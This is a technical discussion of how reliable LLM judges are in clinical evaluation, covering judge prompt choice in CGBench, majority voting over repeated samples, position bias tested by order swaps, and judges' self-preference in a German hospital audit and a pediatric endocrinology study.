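Queen and colleagues chose the second prompt because it had the highest F1. With this prompt, the judge recognized every true match but also accepted 55% of the non-matches. A yes from this judge is therefore weak evidence that two explanations agree, while a no is strong evidence that they do not.

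The figures in the table cannot all be right if they describe the same set of explanations, as the last column shows. With the second prompt, the judge accepts every match and 55% of non-matches. If there are *r* matches for every non-match, then F1 = 2*r* / (2*r* + 0.55), and setting this equal to 0.744 gives *r* ≈ 0.80. The same calculation gives 0.50 for the first prompt and 1.25 for the third. But this ratio depends only on the human labels, so it should not change with the prompt.

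With the third prompt, the judge rejects the same number of non-matches as with the first but recognizes fewer matches. If both prompts were scored on the same labeled set, the third prompt's F1 would have to be lower, but the published F1 is more than 0.10 higher. The cause may be a misprint, a different way of computing F1, or different exclusions for each prompt. As of January 2026, the only version of the preprint was the original from 13 October 2025, and its table had not been corrected.

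The second prompt is still the best choice despite this problem, because its sensitivity and specificity are both at least as high as those of the other two. But the ranking of the other two would change if matches and non-matches were equally common. The F1 scores would then be 0.76 with no context, 0.78 with the second prompt and 0.69 with the full paper. The judge would therefore do worse with the full paper than with no context, whereas the published scores put the full-paper version a close second.

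These differences are also small for a sample of 40 explanations. If 20 of them were non-matches, the gap between a specificity of 0.375 and one of 0.45 would be one or two explanations, and the 95% confidence interval around 0.45 would run from about 0.26 to 0.66. The reported margins of error are 0.004 or less, far too narrow for a sample of this size.

It is still surprising that the paper did not help, and Queen and colleagues offer two guesses as to why. The judge may have assessed whether the explanations were correct instead of only whether they agreed, or the long text may have distracted it from the comparison. The first guess fits the pattern of errors. A judge that checks both explanations against the paper might answer no when both make the same questionable claim, which would reduce sensitivity, as happened here. The second is also plausible, since judges have struggled with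 long context elsewhere. In *Does Context Matter?*, Xu, Bansal and colleagues (2025) tested judges on assessing answers against supplied documents, and the best judge, o1, barely reached 55% when a verdict had to be correct in both orders. Newer models handle long documents better, so this may be less of a problem now.

Giving the judge an unrelated paper of the same length could distinguish between the two guesses. If sensitivity fell just as far, length would be the likely cause. If it fell only with the relevant paper, the judge would probably be checking correctness.

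More context can help. In the study by Kumar and colleagues, the original article helped judges of news summaries, but those judges needed it to find mistakes. A judge that only compares two explanations needs enough information to understand them, which for a clinical case usually means the question and the patient's details. If the evaluator also wants to know whether the candidate explanation is faithful to the source, it is safer to ask in a separate prompt.

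### Twenty samples and a majority vote

Queen and colleagues sample the judge 20 times at a temperature of 1.0, show the explanations in both orders to offset any effect of order, and take the majority verdict. Temperature controls how random the choice of each word is. Near 0 the model almost always picks the most likely word, while at 1.0 it picks less likely ones more often. They do not specify whether the 20 samples cover both orders or each order has its own 20. The total is even in either case (20 or 40), so ties are possible.

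Single verdicts at this temperature are noisy. *Reliability without Validity* (2026) cites earlier tests in which judges repeated their verdict more than 95% of the time at temperature 0 but as little as 70% of the time at temperature 1. Taking a majority vote over repeated runs removes much of this noise. If a judge correctly labels a particular pair of explanations as matching in 80% of its runs, a majority of 20 independent runs will label it correctly more than 99% of the time.

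About 20 votes should be enough for a stable result. In *The Coin Flip Judge?*, two OpenAI models compared pairs of answers to 29 questions, 50 times each. On average, 13.6% of the verdicts on a question differed from the majority verdict. Eleven votes had a 95% chance of giving the same majority as all 50, and the most variable questions needed 15. The answers in each pair were deliberately close in quality, so clearer comparisons would need fewer votes.

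But the verdict that a vote settles on may be wrong. Suppose that two explanations do not match and that the judge says "match" in 60% of its runs. The chance that at least 11 of 20 independent runs say "match" is

P = Σ C(20, *k*) × 0.6^*k* × 0.4^(20−*k*), for *k* = 11 to 20, ≈ 0.76

where C(20, *k*) is the number of ways to choose *k* runs out of 20. Voting has raised the probability of an error from 60% to 76%. There is a 12% chance of a tie, and the majority is correct only 13% of the time. The table gives the result for other non-matches.

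| Chance that one run wrongly says "match" | Chance of a wrong majority | Chance of a tie |
|---|---|---|
| 30% | 2% | 3% |
| 40% | 13% | 12% |
| 50% | 41% | 18% |
| 60% | 76% | 12% |
| 70% | 95% | 3% |

Voting pushes each verdict toward the answer the judge gives most often. It corrects occasional errors on non-matches the judge usually rejects, but makes errors nearly certain on those it usually accepts. If the judge wrongly accepts half the non-matches 30% of the time and the other half 70% of the time, a single run accepts 50% of them overall and the majority vote accepts about 48%. The verdicts become far more repeatable, but specificity hardly changes. *Black-Box Reliability Certification for AI Agents via Self-Consistency Sampling and Conformal Calibration* (2026) gives this as the reason for treating a judge's bias as something more calls cannot reduce.

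Real judges behave much like the ones in this example. *When the Judge Changes, So Does the Measurement* (Yang, Hou and Yang, 2026) estimated how strongly a judge's errors are correlated across repeated runs on the same item. A correlation of 0 means each run is an independent attempt, and 1 means the judge is always right on some items and always wrong on the rest. The correlation was between 0.94 and 0.97 for Qwen3 judges on a set of deliberately misleading answer pairs. The smallest of these judges was correct 46.3% of the time with one vote, 47.5% with three and 48.2% with five.

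By their formula, five independent votes would raise a judge's accuracy from 70% to 84%, but votes with a correlation of 0.95 would leave it at 70%. Judges from another model family, MiniMax, had lower correlations (0.66 to 0.71) but still gained much less than they would have if their votes were independent. Combining different models did not make the errors independent either.

Majority voting helps when a judge is usually right but erratic. *Rating Roulette* (2025) reports that the majority of three runs matched human ratings better than a single run did on average, and for two models it beat even the best single run. But Queen and colleagues found no benefit over a single answer in another CGBench task, where models decided whether a paper satisfied a given code. They used a temperature of 0.2 there, so the repeated answers probably differed little.

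The errors in that task also tended toward yes. Five of the eight models marked the code as satisfied for 61% to 68% of the papers, while the curators did so for 43%. A similar bias would explain the judge's sensitivity of 1.00 and specificity of 0.45. If the manual check used the same voting procedure as the main results, the non-matches that the judge accepted had already been through a vote, so taking more samples would be unlikely to remove them.

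A stricter rule for accepting a match could remove some false matches. If the judge had to return "match" in at least 15 of 20 runs, a non-match that it accepts in 60% of runs would pass 13% of the time, down from 76%, while a true match that it accepts in 95% of runs would still pass almost always. The CGBench judge had a sensitivity of 1.00, so it could lose some sensitivity in exchange for fewer false matches. The rule does little about a non-match that the judge accepts in 90% of runs, which would still pass 99% of the time.

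*Beyond Consensus* (2025) describes the same limit with groups of different judges. The judges assessed feedback on 366 incorrect programs by high school students and recognized more than 96% of the valid feedback but less than 25% of the invalid feedback. Letting a minority of judges veto an acceptance worked better than a majority vote, but this could not make up for how rarely individual judges objected.

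Taking a majority vote over repeated runs of one prompt also doesn't remove the effect of its wording. In *The Coin Flip Judge?*, switching to an equivalent prompt changed the majority verdict in 5 of 20 cases, even though each majority came from 20 runs. Spreading the samples over several phrasings of the question is therefore better. Subasic and colleagues found that combining five phrasings made verdicts considerably more stable, and that a selective version kept 86% of the gain with about twice the computation of a single prompt instead of five times. But if all the phrasings bias the judge toward yes, the combined verdict will have the same bias.

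### Agreement rates and the curators' style

Queen and colleagues used the second prompt to grade three models. Each model worked first without examples and then with 30 earlier ClinGen decisions as examples. Each example included the variant, disease, inheritance, code and curator's explanation, but not the paper.

| Model | Agreement without examples | Agreement with 30 examples |
|---|---|---|
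| GPT-4o | 48.6% | 70.4% |
| Llama 4 | 53.4% | 56.4% |
| o4-mini | 65.7% | 68.3% |

GPT-4o's gain of almost 22 percentage points is more than five times its standard error. For each of the other two models, the gain is smaller than the standard error of either score and could be due to chance. These rates are based on the judge's verdicts, so the 70.4% includes an unknown number of non-matches that the judge wrongly accepted. Estimating true agreement from it requires correcting for the judge's errors.

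Queen and colleagues suggest that the examples let models match the style of the curators' explanations, which made the judge more likely to call the explanations similar. If so, part of the gain does not come from better reasoning. The prompt tells the judge to disregard wording, but it may not do so. The judge already accepts more than half of the non-matches, so a familiar format and vocabulary may easily affect its decisions.

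The examples could also have taught the model what to include, because thirty curators' explanations show which findings curators consider decisive and how much detail they draw from a paper. A model that learns from curators to cite the number of affected relatives has moved closer to the experts in content as well as in style. The two columns also cover different cases. The judge is given only explanations that accompany the right code, and GPT-4o found the exact code within five attempts for about 43% of the cases without examples and 53% with them. The added cases may have been easier or harder to explain than the rest.

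The published results cannot separate these effects, but a fairly simple experiment could. The researchers could have the explanations that GPT-4o wrote without examples rewritten in the curators' style, with every factual claim unchanged, and submit them to the same judge. If agreement rose from 48.6% to close to 70%, style would account for most of the gain. A clinician would have to confirm that the claims had not changed, and should do so without knowing the judge's verdicts.

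## Showing the two explanations in both orders

A judge that compares two explanations has a position bias if its verdict depends partly on which one it reads first. The usual test is an order swap, in which the judge makes each comparison twice, with the explanations in opposite order. The flip rate is the share of comparisons in which the verdict changes.

### Early findings and possible causes

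Zheng, Chiang and colleagues (2023), in *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge with MT-Bench and Chatbot Arena*, had GPT-3.5 answer each of 80 general questions twice, producing pairs of very similar answers. Three models then judged each pair in both orders. GPT-4 gave the same verdict in both orders on 65% of pairs, GPT-3.5 on 46% and Claude-v1 on 24%. Claude-v1 favored the first answer in 75% of cases. Renaming the two assistants in the prompt raised its consistency to 56%, so part of its bias was a preference for the name "Assistant A".

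*Large Language Models are not Fair Evaluators* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2023) showed that the order of the answers could badly distort a comparison between two models. With ChatGPT as the judge, Vicuna-13B beat ChatGPT's own answers on 2.5% of questions when Vicuna's answer came first and on 82.5% when it came second, even though the prompt instructed the judge not to let the order affect its verdict. GPT-4 tended to favor the first answer instead. It changed its verdict on 46% of these pairs when the order was reversed, but on only 5% when Vicuna faced a weaker model.

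Both teams proposed remedies that are still in use. Zheng and colleagues declared a winner only if the same answer won in both orders, and otherwise recorded a tie. They also suggested assigning positions at random when there are many comparisons. Wang and colleagues averaged the scores from the two orders.

In *Judging the Judges*, Shi, Ma and colleagues (2024) extended the tests to 15 judges and more than 150,000 evaluations. They also repeated identical prompts and concluded that random variation could not explain why capable judges flipped their verdicts when the order changed. The same judge could favor the first slot on one task and the second on another. Answer length made little difference, but judges flipped much more often when the answers were close in quality. Part of this last result follows from how the researchers measured quality. They inferred it from the judge's own verdicts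 and counted each inconsistent pair as a tie, so when a judge flipped often on two models' answers, those models were bound to look closely matched.

The cause of position bias is still uncertain. Zheng and colleagues suspected the training data or the design of the models, which process text from left to right. A judge processes the first explanation without the second, but processes the second with the first as context. This asymmetry could make position affect the judgment, but it does not explain why some judges favor whichever explanation comes first and others favor whichever comes second.

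The layout of the prompt also partly explains why judges favor one position. Zarei, Chang and colleagues (2026), in *Disentangling and Mitigating Biases in LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation of Summaries*, had four judges compare summaries of 200 news articles, all cut to about a tenth of the article's length. They placed the article either before or after the two summaries. In seven of the eight combinations of judge and layout, the judge favored the summary next to the article. With the article first, DeepSeek-V3.1 chose the first slot in both orders on 52% of pairs and the second slot in both orders on 1%. With the article last, it chose the first slot in both orders on 7% and the second on 26%. If a clinical prompt includes the patient's case, the judge could likewise favor the explanation next to it.

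Zarei and colleagues suggest that judges choose by position when they cannot tell which text is better. Their evidence is mixed. Judges flipped on pairs that were barely more alike in wording and structure than the pairs they judged consistently. But texts with similar wording can differ in quality, so this is a weak test of the idea.

### What an order swap measures

Suppose a judge has to choose the better of two explanations, an expert's reference and a model's candidate. Let *p*1 be the chance that it chooses the reference when the reference comes first, and *p*2 the chance when the reference comes second. Then:

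preference for the reference's content = (*p*1 + *p*2) / 2

position effect = *p*1 − *p*2

A positive position effect means the judge favors whichever answer is shown first. For ChatGPT's verdicts on Vicuna, the same formulas give an average of 42.5% and a position effect of −80 percentage points. From the average alone, this would look like an ordinary, fairly close contest.

If the two runs are independent, the chance of a flip on a given pair is

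flip rate = *p*1(1 − *p*2) + *p*2(1 − *p*1)

The first term is the chance of choosing the first slot both times, and the second is the chance of choosing the second slot both times. The table applies the formulas to four imaginary judges.

| Judge | *p*1 | *p*2 | Preference for content | Position effect | Flip rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always chooses the reference | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Chooses at random | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0 | 0.5 |
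| Always chooses the first slot | 1 | 0 | 0.5 | 1 | 1 |
| Favors the reference and the first slot | 0.9 | 0.5 | 0.7 | 0.4 | 0.5 |

A judge that chooses at random flips half the time, and one that follows position alone always flips, so a flip rate well above 50% suggests that position is driving the verdicts. In *Are We on the Right Way to Assessing LLM-as-a-Judge?* (2025), the small model Llama3-8B was inconsistent on 76% of 1,120 pairs, compared with 44% for Qwen3-4B and 25% for Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite. If the judge can also call a tie, random choice among the three verdicts is inconsistent two thirds of the time, which is still below Llama3-8B's 76%.

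The flip rate also limits a judge's accuracy. When a judge has to pick a winner and flips, exactly one of its two verdicts is right. *Will the Judge Flip?* (2026) points out that the judge's accuracies in the two orders therefore add up to 100% on those pairs. A judge that flips on 30% of pairs can be right at most 85% of the time, averaged over both orders. The paper also tests whether a model's internal activity during the first run can predict a flip. That could make the second run unnecessary, but only for evaluators with access to the model's internals.

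Evaluators can use McNemar's test to check whether flips lean toward one slot. In a hypothetical example, a judge compares 100 pairs once in each order.

| | Reference second: chooses reference | Reference second: chooses candidate | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reference first: chooses reference | 50 | 24 | 74 |
| Reference first: chooses candidate | 6 | 20 | 26 |
| Total | 56 | 44 | 100 |

The judge is consistent on 70 pairs and flips on 30. It chooses the first slot twice on 24 of those and the second slot twice on 6. McNemar's test sets the consistent pairs aside and asks whether the flips are lopsided. Without a position effect, each flip would be equally likely to go either way, so about 15 would go each way. The test statistic is

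(24 − 6)² / (24 + 6) = 10.8

A value above 3.84 would occur by chance less than 5% of the time, so this judge almost certainly favors the first slot. The same two numbers give an effect of (24 − 6)/100, or 18 percentage points, which matches 74% − 56%.

If the flips had instead split 16 to 14, the statistic would be 0.13. The flip rate would still be 30%, but there would be no evidence that the judge favors one slot overall. The flips might be noise, or the judge might favor the first slot on some pairs and the second on others.

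### Telling position bias from noise

One run in each order is not enough to tell whether position affects a judge's choice on a single pair. In the table of imaginary judges, the random judge and the last judge both flip half the time, but only the last judge has a position effect. Ten runs in each order would usually distinguish them. The random judge would choose the reference about five times in each order, while the last judge would choose it about nine times when it came first and about five times when it came second.

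Repeating the identical prompt also shows how often verdicts across a whole set change from noise alone. If order made no difference, swapping the texts would change verdicts about as often. Zarei and colleagues made this comparison on 50 of their articles, with three runs per prompt and no option to call a tie.

| Judge | Verdicts that change when the prompt is repeated | Pairs that flip when the order is swapped |
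|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | 1.6% | 45% to 47% |
| DeepSeek-V3.1 | 4.1% | 31% to 33% |
| GPT-5-mini | 12.8% | 42% to 46% |
| GPT-OSS-120b | 14.9% | 21% to 26% |

The order of the explanations causes almost all of GPT-4o-mini's flips. Noise alone could account for more than half of GPT-OSS-120b's flips. In the full set of articles with the same layout, GPT-OSS-120b's flips also split almost evenly, with the model choosing whichever explanation came first in both orders for 11% of pairs and whichever came second for 12%.

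Repeating a prompt without swapping the texts can give false reassurance, because a judge that always chose the first slot would give the same verdict every time. *Reliability without Validity* tested 21 judges and found something like this pattern in two, Gemini 2.5 Flash and Qwen 3 8B, which repeated their verdicts almost perfectly but had the two largest position biases.

Dividing a fixed number of runs between the two orders is therefore better than using one order for all of them. Wang and colleagues found that three runs in each order matched human verdicts slightly more often than six runs in a single order (62.5% versus 60.9% for GPT-4, and 58.7% versus 55.6% for ChatGPT). With 80 questions, these differences amount to only one or two answers.

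### Position bias in recent models

Some recent judges show almost no overall position bias, but newer or larger models are not always less biased. *Reliability without Validity* measured how far the share of verdicts favoring the answer shown first was from 50% for each judge on a set of chatbot answers. If a judge never calls a tie, doubling this difference gives the size of the position effect.

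| Judge | Distance from 50% | Approximate position effect |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 0.2 points | 0.4 points |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 0.4 points | 0.8 points |
| GPT-5.4-mini | 1.3 points | 3 points |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 3.8 points | 8 points |
| GPT-5.4 | 8.3 points | 17 points |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 12.5 points | 25 points |
| Qwen 3 8B | 19.2 points | 38 points |

GPT-5.4 was more biased than its smaller version, and the two versions of Gemini 2.5 were near opposite ends of the range. These figures are net, so a judge that favored the first slot on half the pairs and the second on the other half would score zero. Evaluators therefore need the flip rate as well.

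A judge with little position bias on one task can have a strong bias on another. Claude Haiku 4.5 was 4.1 points from an even split on the chatbot answers. But when it compared news summaries in *BayesJudge* (2026), it chose the second slot in both orders 794 times and the first slot in both orders once. GPT-4o-mini also had a small bias on chatbot answers (4.7 points) but strongly preferred the second slot on summaries (273 to 27). DeepSeek-V4-Flash was more balanced on summaries, at 68 to 38. An evaluator therefore has to test the judge on clinical explanations, with the same prompt that the judge will use for grading.

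A judge that can answer "Equal" doesn't have to guess when it finds no difference between two explanations. In the study by Zarei and colleagues, however, allowing this answer made the two orders disagree more often in six of eight combinations of judge and layout. With the article first, GPT-5-mini chose opposite winners on 13% of pairs when ties were allowed, down from 27%. But on another 26%, it called a tie in one order and chose a winner in the other.

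Ties worked better when the judge graded each quality separately and first wrote an assessment of each summary on its own. Together, these assessments and the tie option cut disagreement between the orders by 44% to 65%, compared with grading each quality without either. Most of the agreement came from ties. The judges called a tie in both orders on 51% to 67% of comparisons and chose the same winner in both on only 9% to 29%. Zarei and colleagues had no human verdicts, so it is unclear how many of the ties were justified.

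Disagreement was also more common when judges compared how much important information the summaries preserved, which matters most for clinical explanations, than when they compared fluency. Even with both changes, the median rates were 43% and 4%, respectively.

### Order effects when the judge scores one text

Pointwise grading avoids the effect of candidate order because each prompt contains only one response. DeShong, Kannan and colleagues (2026) chose it for this reason in *Screening LLM Judges Without Ground Truth*, when they evaluated an AI coach for dental hygiene students. But if the prompt lists possible scores or criteria, their order can still affect the result.

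Xu, Hirasawa and colleagues (2026), in *Am I More Pointwise or Pairwise?*, tested this with six open-weight judges (models that anyone can download and run). They rotated five score descriptions so that each score appeared equally often in each place. A judge without position bias would choose each place 20% of the time. On a set of news summaries, Gemma-3-27B chose the first place 12% of the time and the last 31%, while GPT-OSS-20B chose the first 28% of the time and the last 17%. GPT-OSS-120B chose each place about equally often.

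The bias also appeared with only two options, and for Gemma-3-27B it was larger than with five. Averaged over four datasets, the model's preference was equivalent to choosing one position about 59% of the time and the other 41%. The options in this test were descriptions of quality, but a question that ends "answer yes or no" also presents two options in a fixed order. An evaluator can check whether the order affects the answers by asking some of the questions with "no or yes".

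The order of criteria affects their scores when a judge scores several in one prompt. Xu and colleagues found a statistically significant effect in 58 of 60 tests, and in the most extreme case moving a criterion changed its average score by 0.8 points on a five-point scale. In step-by-step grading, if the judge marks a whole list of expert steps at once, a step might be more likely to get credit at the top of the list than at the bottom.

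Such shifts can change which answer ranks first. The researchers ranked four answers to each prompt in two ways, by average score over ten orders of the score descriptions and by average score over ten repeats of one order. The two rankings had different top answers on 15% to 41% of prompts. Even on the two datasets where the judge also received a reference answer, the top answer differed on 15% to 36% of prompts. Some of these changes probably reflect near-ties among the answers, since the top answer often changed even with GPT-OSS-120B, the least biased judge.

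Telling the judge to ignore the order of the options had almost no effect, consistent with what Wang and colleagues found three years earlier. Adding two worked examples, one at each end of the scale, reduced the bias by about a third. The most useful remedy was averaging scores over different orders. Using ten orders brought the scores closer to human ratings, mainly for strongly biased judges. Three orders achieved 70% of that gain and five achieved 87%, while ten repeats of the same order achieved 8%.

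### Preference and agreement are different tests

In a pairwise preference task, the judge must choose the first or the second text, so a judge with no preference based on content can still choose by position. When the question is whether two explanations agree, the judge answers yes or no, and neither answer corresponds to a position.

Agreement is also symmetric, so the correct answer is the same whichever explanation the judge reads first. Any effect of order is therefore an error, even in close cases. A judge may have no good reason to prefer either of two explanations of nearly equal quality, but the order it reads them in does not affect whether they say the same thing.

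The flip rate of a judge that ignores content also depends on the type of question. Such a judge always flips on preference questions if it follows position, but never flips on agreement questions if it always says yes. If a judge says yes at random with probability *q*, its flip rate is 2*q*(1 − *q*), which is 50% when *q* is 0.5 but only 18% when *q* is 0.9. A low flip rate is therefore weak evidence in favor of a judge that says yes to most pairs, and evaluators also have to check its specificity.

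Some questions that appear to measure agreement are not symmetric. Suppose a candidate explanation for the girl with adrenal insufficiency gives three of the expert's five steps correctly and omits the other two. The expert's explanation covers everything in the candidate, but not vice versa. If an evaluator asks whether the second text covers the first, the correct answer changes when the texts are swapped. To test only for position, the evaluator has to move the labels "reference" and "candidate" with their texts. The labels may have their own effect, as "Assistant A" did for Claude-v1. An evaluator who uses neutral labels can swap those separately.

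The measurements above concern preferences and quality scores, so they do not show how large the order effect is for agreement questions. In CGBench, Queen and colleagues asked an agreement question in both orders, but they pooled the votes and did not report the orders separately.

### Combining the two verdicts

When a judge's choice flips with the order, the evaluator has to decide how to count that pair. The next table shows the results of four methods on the 100 comparisons in the McNemar example, where the judge chose the reference in both orders 50 times, chose the candidate in both orders 20 times and flipped 30 times. The result for the last method is based on the assumption that clinicians prefer the reference in 9 of the 30 flipped pairs.

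| Treatment of flips | Result |
|---|---|
| Average the two orders | Reference preferred in 65% |
| Count flips as ties | Reference wins 50%, ties 30%, candidate wins 20% |
| Discard flips | Reference preferred in 71% of the remaining 70 pairs |
| Send flips to clinicians | Reference preferred in 59% |

Averaging gives each text half of every flipped pair. This balances the advantage of the favored slot, so it is a reasonable way to compare two models over many cases, but it hides how often the judge flipped. A judge that never flipped, choosing the reference 65 times and the candidate 35 times, would also give the reference 65%. Averaging scores hides the same information. On the scale from *Judge's Verdict*, a judge that finds no alignment in one order and an exact match in the other averages 0.5, the same as a judge that finds partial alignment twice.

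A strong position bias can also pull the average toward 50% and make a real preference look weaker than it is. Some statistical models of paired comparisons avoid this by giving order its own term, and *DIAL* (2026) likewise estimates the order effect separately from preference. In a simple version,

log-odds of choosing the reference = *c* + *b* when it comes first, and *c* − *b* when it comes second

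where *c* is the preference for its content and *b* is the pull of the first slot. If *c* is 1 and *b* is 2, the judge chooses the reference 95% of the time when it comes first and 27% when it comes second. The average is 61%, but without the position bias the judge would choose the reference 73% of the time. The model also shows why close pairs flip more often. With *b* equal to 1, the position effect is 46 percentage points when *c* is 0 and 10 points when *c* is 3.

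Counting flips as ties keeps the uncertainty visible, but it mixes pairs whose texts really are equal with pairs where position swayed the judge. Discarding flips leaves only the pairs that were easier for the judge. The resulting 71% would hold for the whole set only if the flipped pairs split the same way as the rest, and the clinicians' verdicts in this example show that they did not.

Sending flips to clinicians costs the most and adds the most information. Wang and colleagues tested a version of this by having humans decide the 20% of questions on which GPT-4's repeated verdicts varied most. Accuracy rose from 62.5% to 73.8%. Some improvement was automatic, because accuracy was measured against the same human verdicts. But the figures imply that GPT-4 had been wrong on 9 of the 16 questions sent to humans and on 21 of the other 64. Instability therefore helped locate errors, but most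 errors were on questions that were not sent to humans.

For a yes-or-no agreement score, an evaluator can also require a yes in both orders. This rule has much the same strengths and limits as the stricter voting rule for the CGBench judge. Whatever the method, publishing the flip rate and its direction alongside the combined score lets readers see how much the result depends on how flips are handled.

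### Order swaps in a German hospital audit

*Cross-paradigm audit of large language model judges for clinical text evaluation* (Pakull, Warmer and colleagues, 2026) tested six open-weight judges on German clinical texts from a university hospital. For the pairwise part, four clinicians compared 35 pairs of discharge summaries on five criteria, including completeness and organization. A human wrote one summary in each pair, and the model Qwen3-235B wrote the other.

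Each judge compared the summaries in both orders. The flip rate ranged from 17% for the reasoning version of Qwen3-235B to 34% for MedGemma-27B, a model with additional medical training. Accuracy, measured against the majority of the clinicians, depended on where the human-written summary appeared.

| Judge | Human text first | Human text second | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| MedGemma-27B | 54% | 30% | 42% |
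| Magistral-Small | 52% | 33% | 42.5% |
| GPT-OSS-120b | 50% | 48% | 49% |

GPT-OSS-120b's accuracy hardly changed, but its verdicts were not necessarily stable, because changes from wrong to right can cancel changes from right to wrong. Even the steadiest judge in the study changed its verdict on 17% of comparisons when the order was swapped. The averages also show that correcting for position would leave these judges far from matching the clinicians' verdicts.

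Pakull and colleagues found that every judge flipped toward the model-written text more often than toward the human-written text, and McNemar's test showed that the imbalance was significant for each judge. The odds ratio, here the number of flips toward the model's text divided by the number toward the human's, ranged from 2.6 for GPT-OSS-120b to 13.8 for MedGemma-27B. MedGemma-27B flipped toward the model's text on 32% of comparisons and toward the human's on 2%.

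The flips are better evidence of position bias than of a preference for model-written text, which is how the researchers interpret them. When a judge flips, each text receives one of the two votes, so whether the flip counts as a move toward the model's text depends on which order the analysis starts from. The accuracy figures suggest that it started from the order with the human text first. If so, a flip toward the model's text means that the judge chose the first text both times. MedGemma-27B's position effect would then be about 32 − 2 = 30 percentage points.

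Noise is unlikely to explain so large an imbalance because random flips should divide about evenly. But the judges' votes varied between runs with different random seeds (the numbers that set the random choices in a model's output), so some individual flips are probably noise. The significance tests may also overstate the evidence if they treat the five criteria as independent, since all five apply to the same 35 pairs.

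The judges also seem to have favored model-written text. Across all the comparisons, the clinicians preferred the human summary 84.6% of the time and the model's 7.4%, and called the rest ties. GPT-OSS-120b, with example judgments in its prompt, preferred the human summary 66.3% of the time and the model's 33.7%. A simple preference for the first slot cannot explain why it chose the model's summary more than four times as often as the clinicians did, because the votes cover both orders and each text came first equally often. Part of the difference is due to the judge never calling a tie, but ties made up only 8% of the clinicians' verdicts.

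Qwen3-235B wrote the model summaries and was also one of the judges, so its verdicts may reflect self-preference. Pakull and colleagues argue that self-preference was not the main cause of the bias because other judges flipped toward the model's text more often than Qwen3-235B did. But if the order of the texts caused those flips, the comparison is weak evidence about self-preference. A better test would average each judge's votes over both orders and check whether Qwen3-235B favored its own summaries more than the other judges did.

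## Models comparing their own reasoning with an expert's: a pediatric endocrinology study

In the German hospital audit, one of the judges had written half of the summaries it was judging. *Measuring Stability Beyond Accuracy in Small Open-Source Medical Large Language Models* (D'Amario, Daniel and colleagues, 2026) describes an experiment in which two small medical models also judged their own writing. Each model compared its own explanation of a case with an expert's, chose the sounder one, and rated how closely the two agreed. It made each comparison twice, so that each explanation came first once. The researchers concluded that the models were biased toward their own reasoning, but the counts could also have other causes.

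### The examination and the models

The cases came from the 2021–2022 edition of Pediatric ESAP, a question bank that specialists in children's hormone disorders use to test themselves. Each item has five options, a correct answer and an expert explanation of all five. The researchers dropped nine of the 100 items for relying on images or graphs. They used the printed explanation as the reference for each of the other 91.

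Six models answered the items, all with fewer than 10 billion parameters, which is small enough to run locally in clinics with few resources. Each model answered under two slightly differently worded prompts, both of which asked for a choice and the reasoning behind it. HuatuoGPT-o1-8B did best at 35%. *Beyond Accuracy in Small Open-Source Medical Large Language Models for Pediatric Endocrinology*, an earlier version of the paper, gives the count as 32 correct answers, while guessing would give about 18. Diabetica-o1, which derives from a model trained on diabetes material, scored 33% and 34%. There is no score for human specialists, so it is unclear how hard the items are.

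These two models then compared the explanations. The prompt contained the case, the question, the options and the two explanations, labeled only as 1 and 2. Each model had to choose the explanation that made more clinical sense and rate how far the two agreed, from 0 (not at all) to 5 (perfectly). Each comparison was run once in each order. The models always picked the most likely next word, so sampling added no random variation.

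D'Amario and colleagues analyzed only the questions that the model had answered wrongly, because its explanations for those necessarily differed from the expert's. The expert's explanation was therefore always the right choice by the exam's standard.

### How often the models chose the expert's text

The flip rates and vote shares in the table are calculated from the published counts and exclude unusable replies, in which the model chose neither text or introduced an unrelated option.

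| Model and prompt | Expert's text in both orders | In one order | In neither | Unusable | Flip rate | Votes for the expert's text |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| HuatuoGPT-o1-8B, first | 27 | 19 | 8 | 5 | 35% | 68% |
| HuatuoGPT-o1-8B, second | 21 | 26 | 4 | 7 | 51% | 67% |
| Diabetica-o1, first | 19 | 22 | 19 | 1 | 37% | 50% |
| Diabetica-o1, second | 16 | 24 | 14 | 6 | 44% | 52% |

The second row adds up to 58, but HuatuoGPT answered 59 items incorrectly under that prompt. The missing item hardly affects the flip rate, which would be between 50% and 52% wherever the item belonged.

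Random choice gives a flip rate of 50% and divides the consistent verdicts evenly. Diabetica-o1 came close to this under the second prompt. It flipped on 24 of its 54 usable items, and its consistent verdicts split 16 to 14, where random choice would have given about 27 flips and 13.5 verdicts each way. Under the first prompt it flipped less often but was no better at recognizing the expert's text, consistently choosing the expert 19 times and itself 19 times.

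Under the first prompt, only 12 of Diabetica-o1's 91 answers were fully interpretable, 34 broke off before the end and 27 contained computer code or formatting commands. The researchers ignored irrelevant material when they recorded the answers, but they do not say whether they removed it before the model compared its explanations with the expert's. If they left it in, the expert's text should have been easy to pick out by appearance alone, which would make the even split more striking.

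HuatuoGPT did better than random choice. Under the second prompt, its consistent choices favored the expert by 21 to 4, a split that random choice would very rarely produce, although its flip rate of 51% was about what guessing would give. Under the first prompt, it flipped on 35% of items (95% confidence interval about 24% to 49%). The samples are too small to show that the two flip rates really differ.

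Even without random sampling, some flips may reflect the models' general sensitivity to prompt changes rather than position bias, because swapping the texts also changes the prompt. When the researchers reworded the examination prompt, HuatuoGPT chose a different option on 36% of items and Diabetica-o1 on 48%, although their accuracy hardly changed. Removing the letters A to E from the options changed 52% of each model's answers. These figures are not directly comparable with the flip rates, because an answer has more ways to change among five options than between two texts.

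Position bias would make the flips favor one slot. McNemar's test would detect it only if HuatuoGPT's 19 flips under the first prompt split at least 14 to 5, and its 26 flips under the second at least 18 to 8. D'Amario and colleagues used the test to compare accuracy between prompts, but they do not report it for the flips.

### The specialist's ratings and the model's agreement scores

A pediatric endocrinologist reviewed the twelve explanations that HuatuoGPT had preferred to the expert's in both orders. The specialist rated their clinical reasoning from 1 to 5, according to how well it followed the diagnostic reasoning used in medical practice. The last column shows HuatuoGPT's score for the agreement between each explanation and the reference, averaged over the two orders.

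| Prompt and item | Specialist's main observation | Specialist's rating (1–5) | Model's agreement score (0–5) |
|---|---|---|---|
| First, 27 | Generally correct, but missed the diagnosis of 5-alpha reductase deficiency | 3 | 4 |
| First, 36 | Reasonable | 4 | 4 |
| First, 37 | Sound thinking on a tricky question about the order of tests | 4 | 4 |
| First, 57 | Generally correct, and some hospitals would run the same test | 4 | 4 |
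| First, 60 | Partly correct about the hormone profile | 3 | 3.5 |
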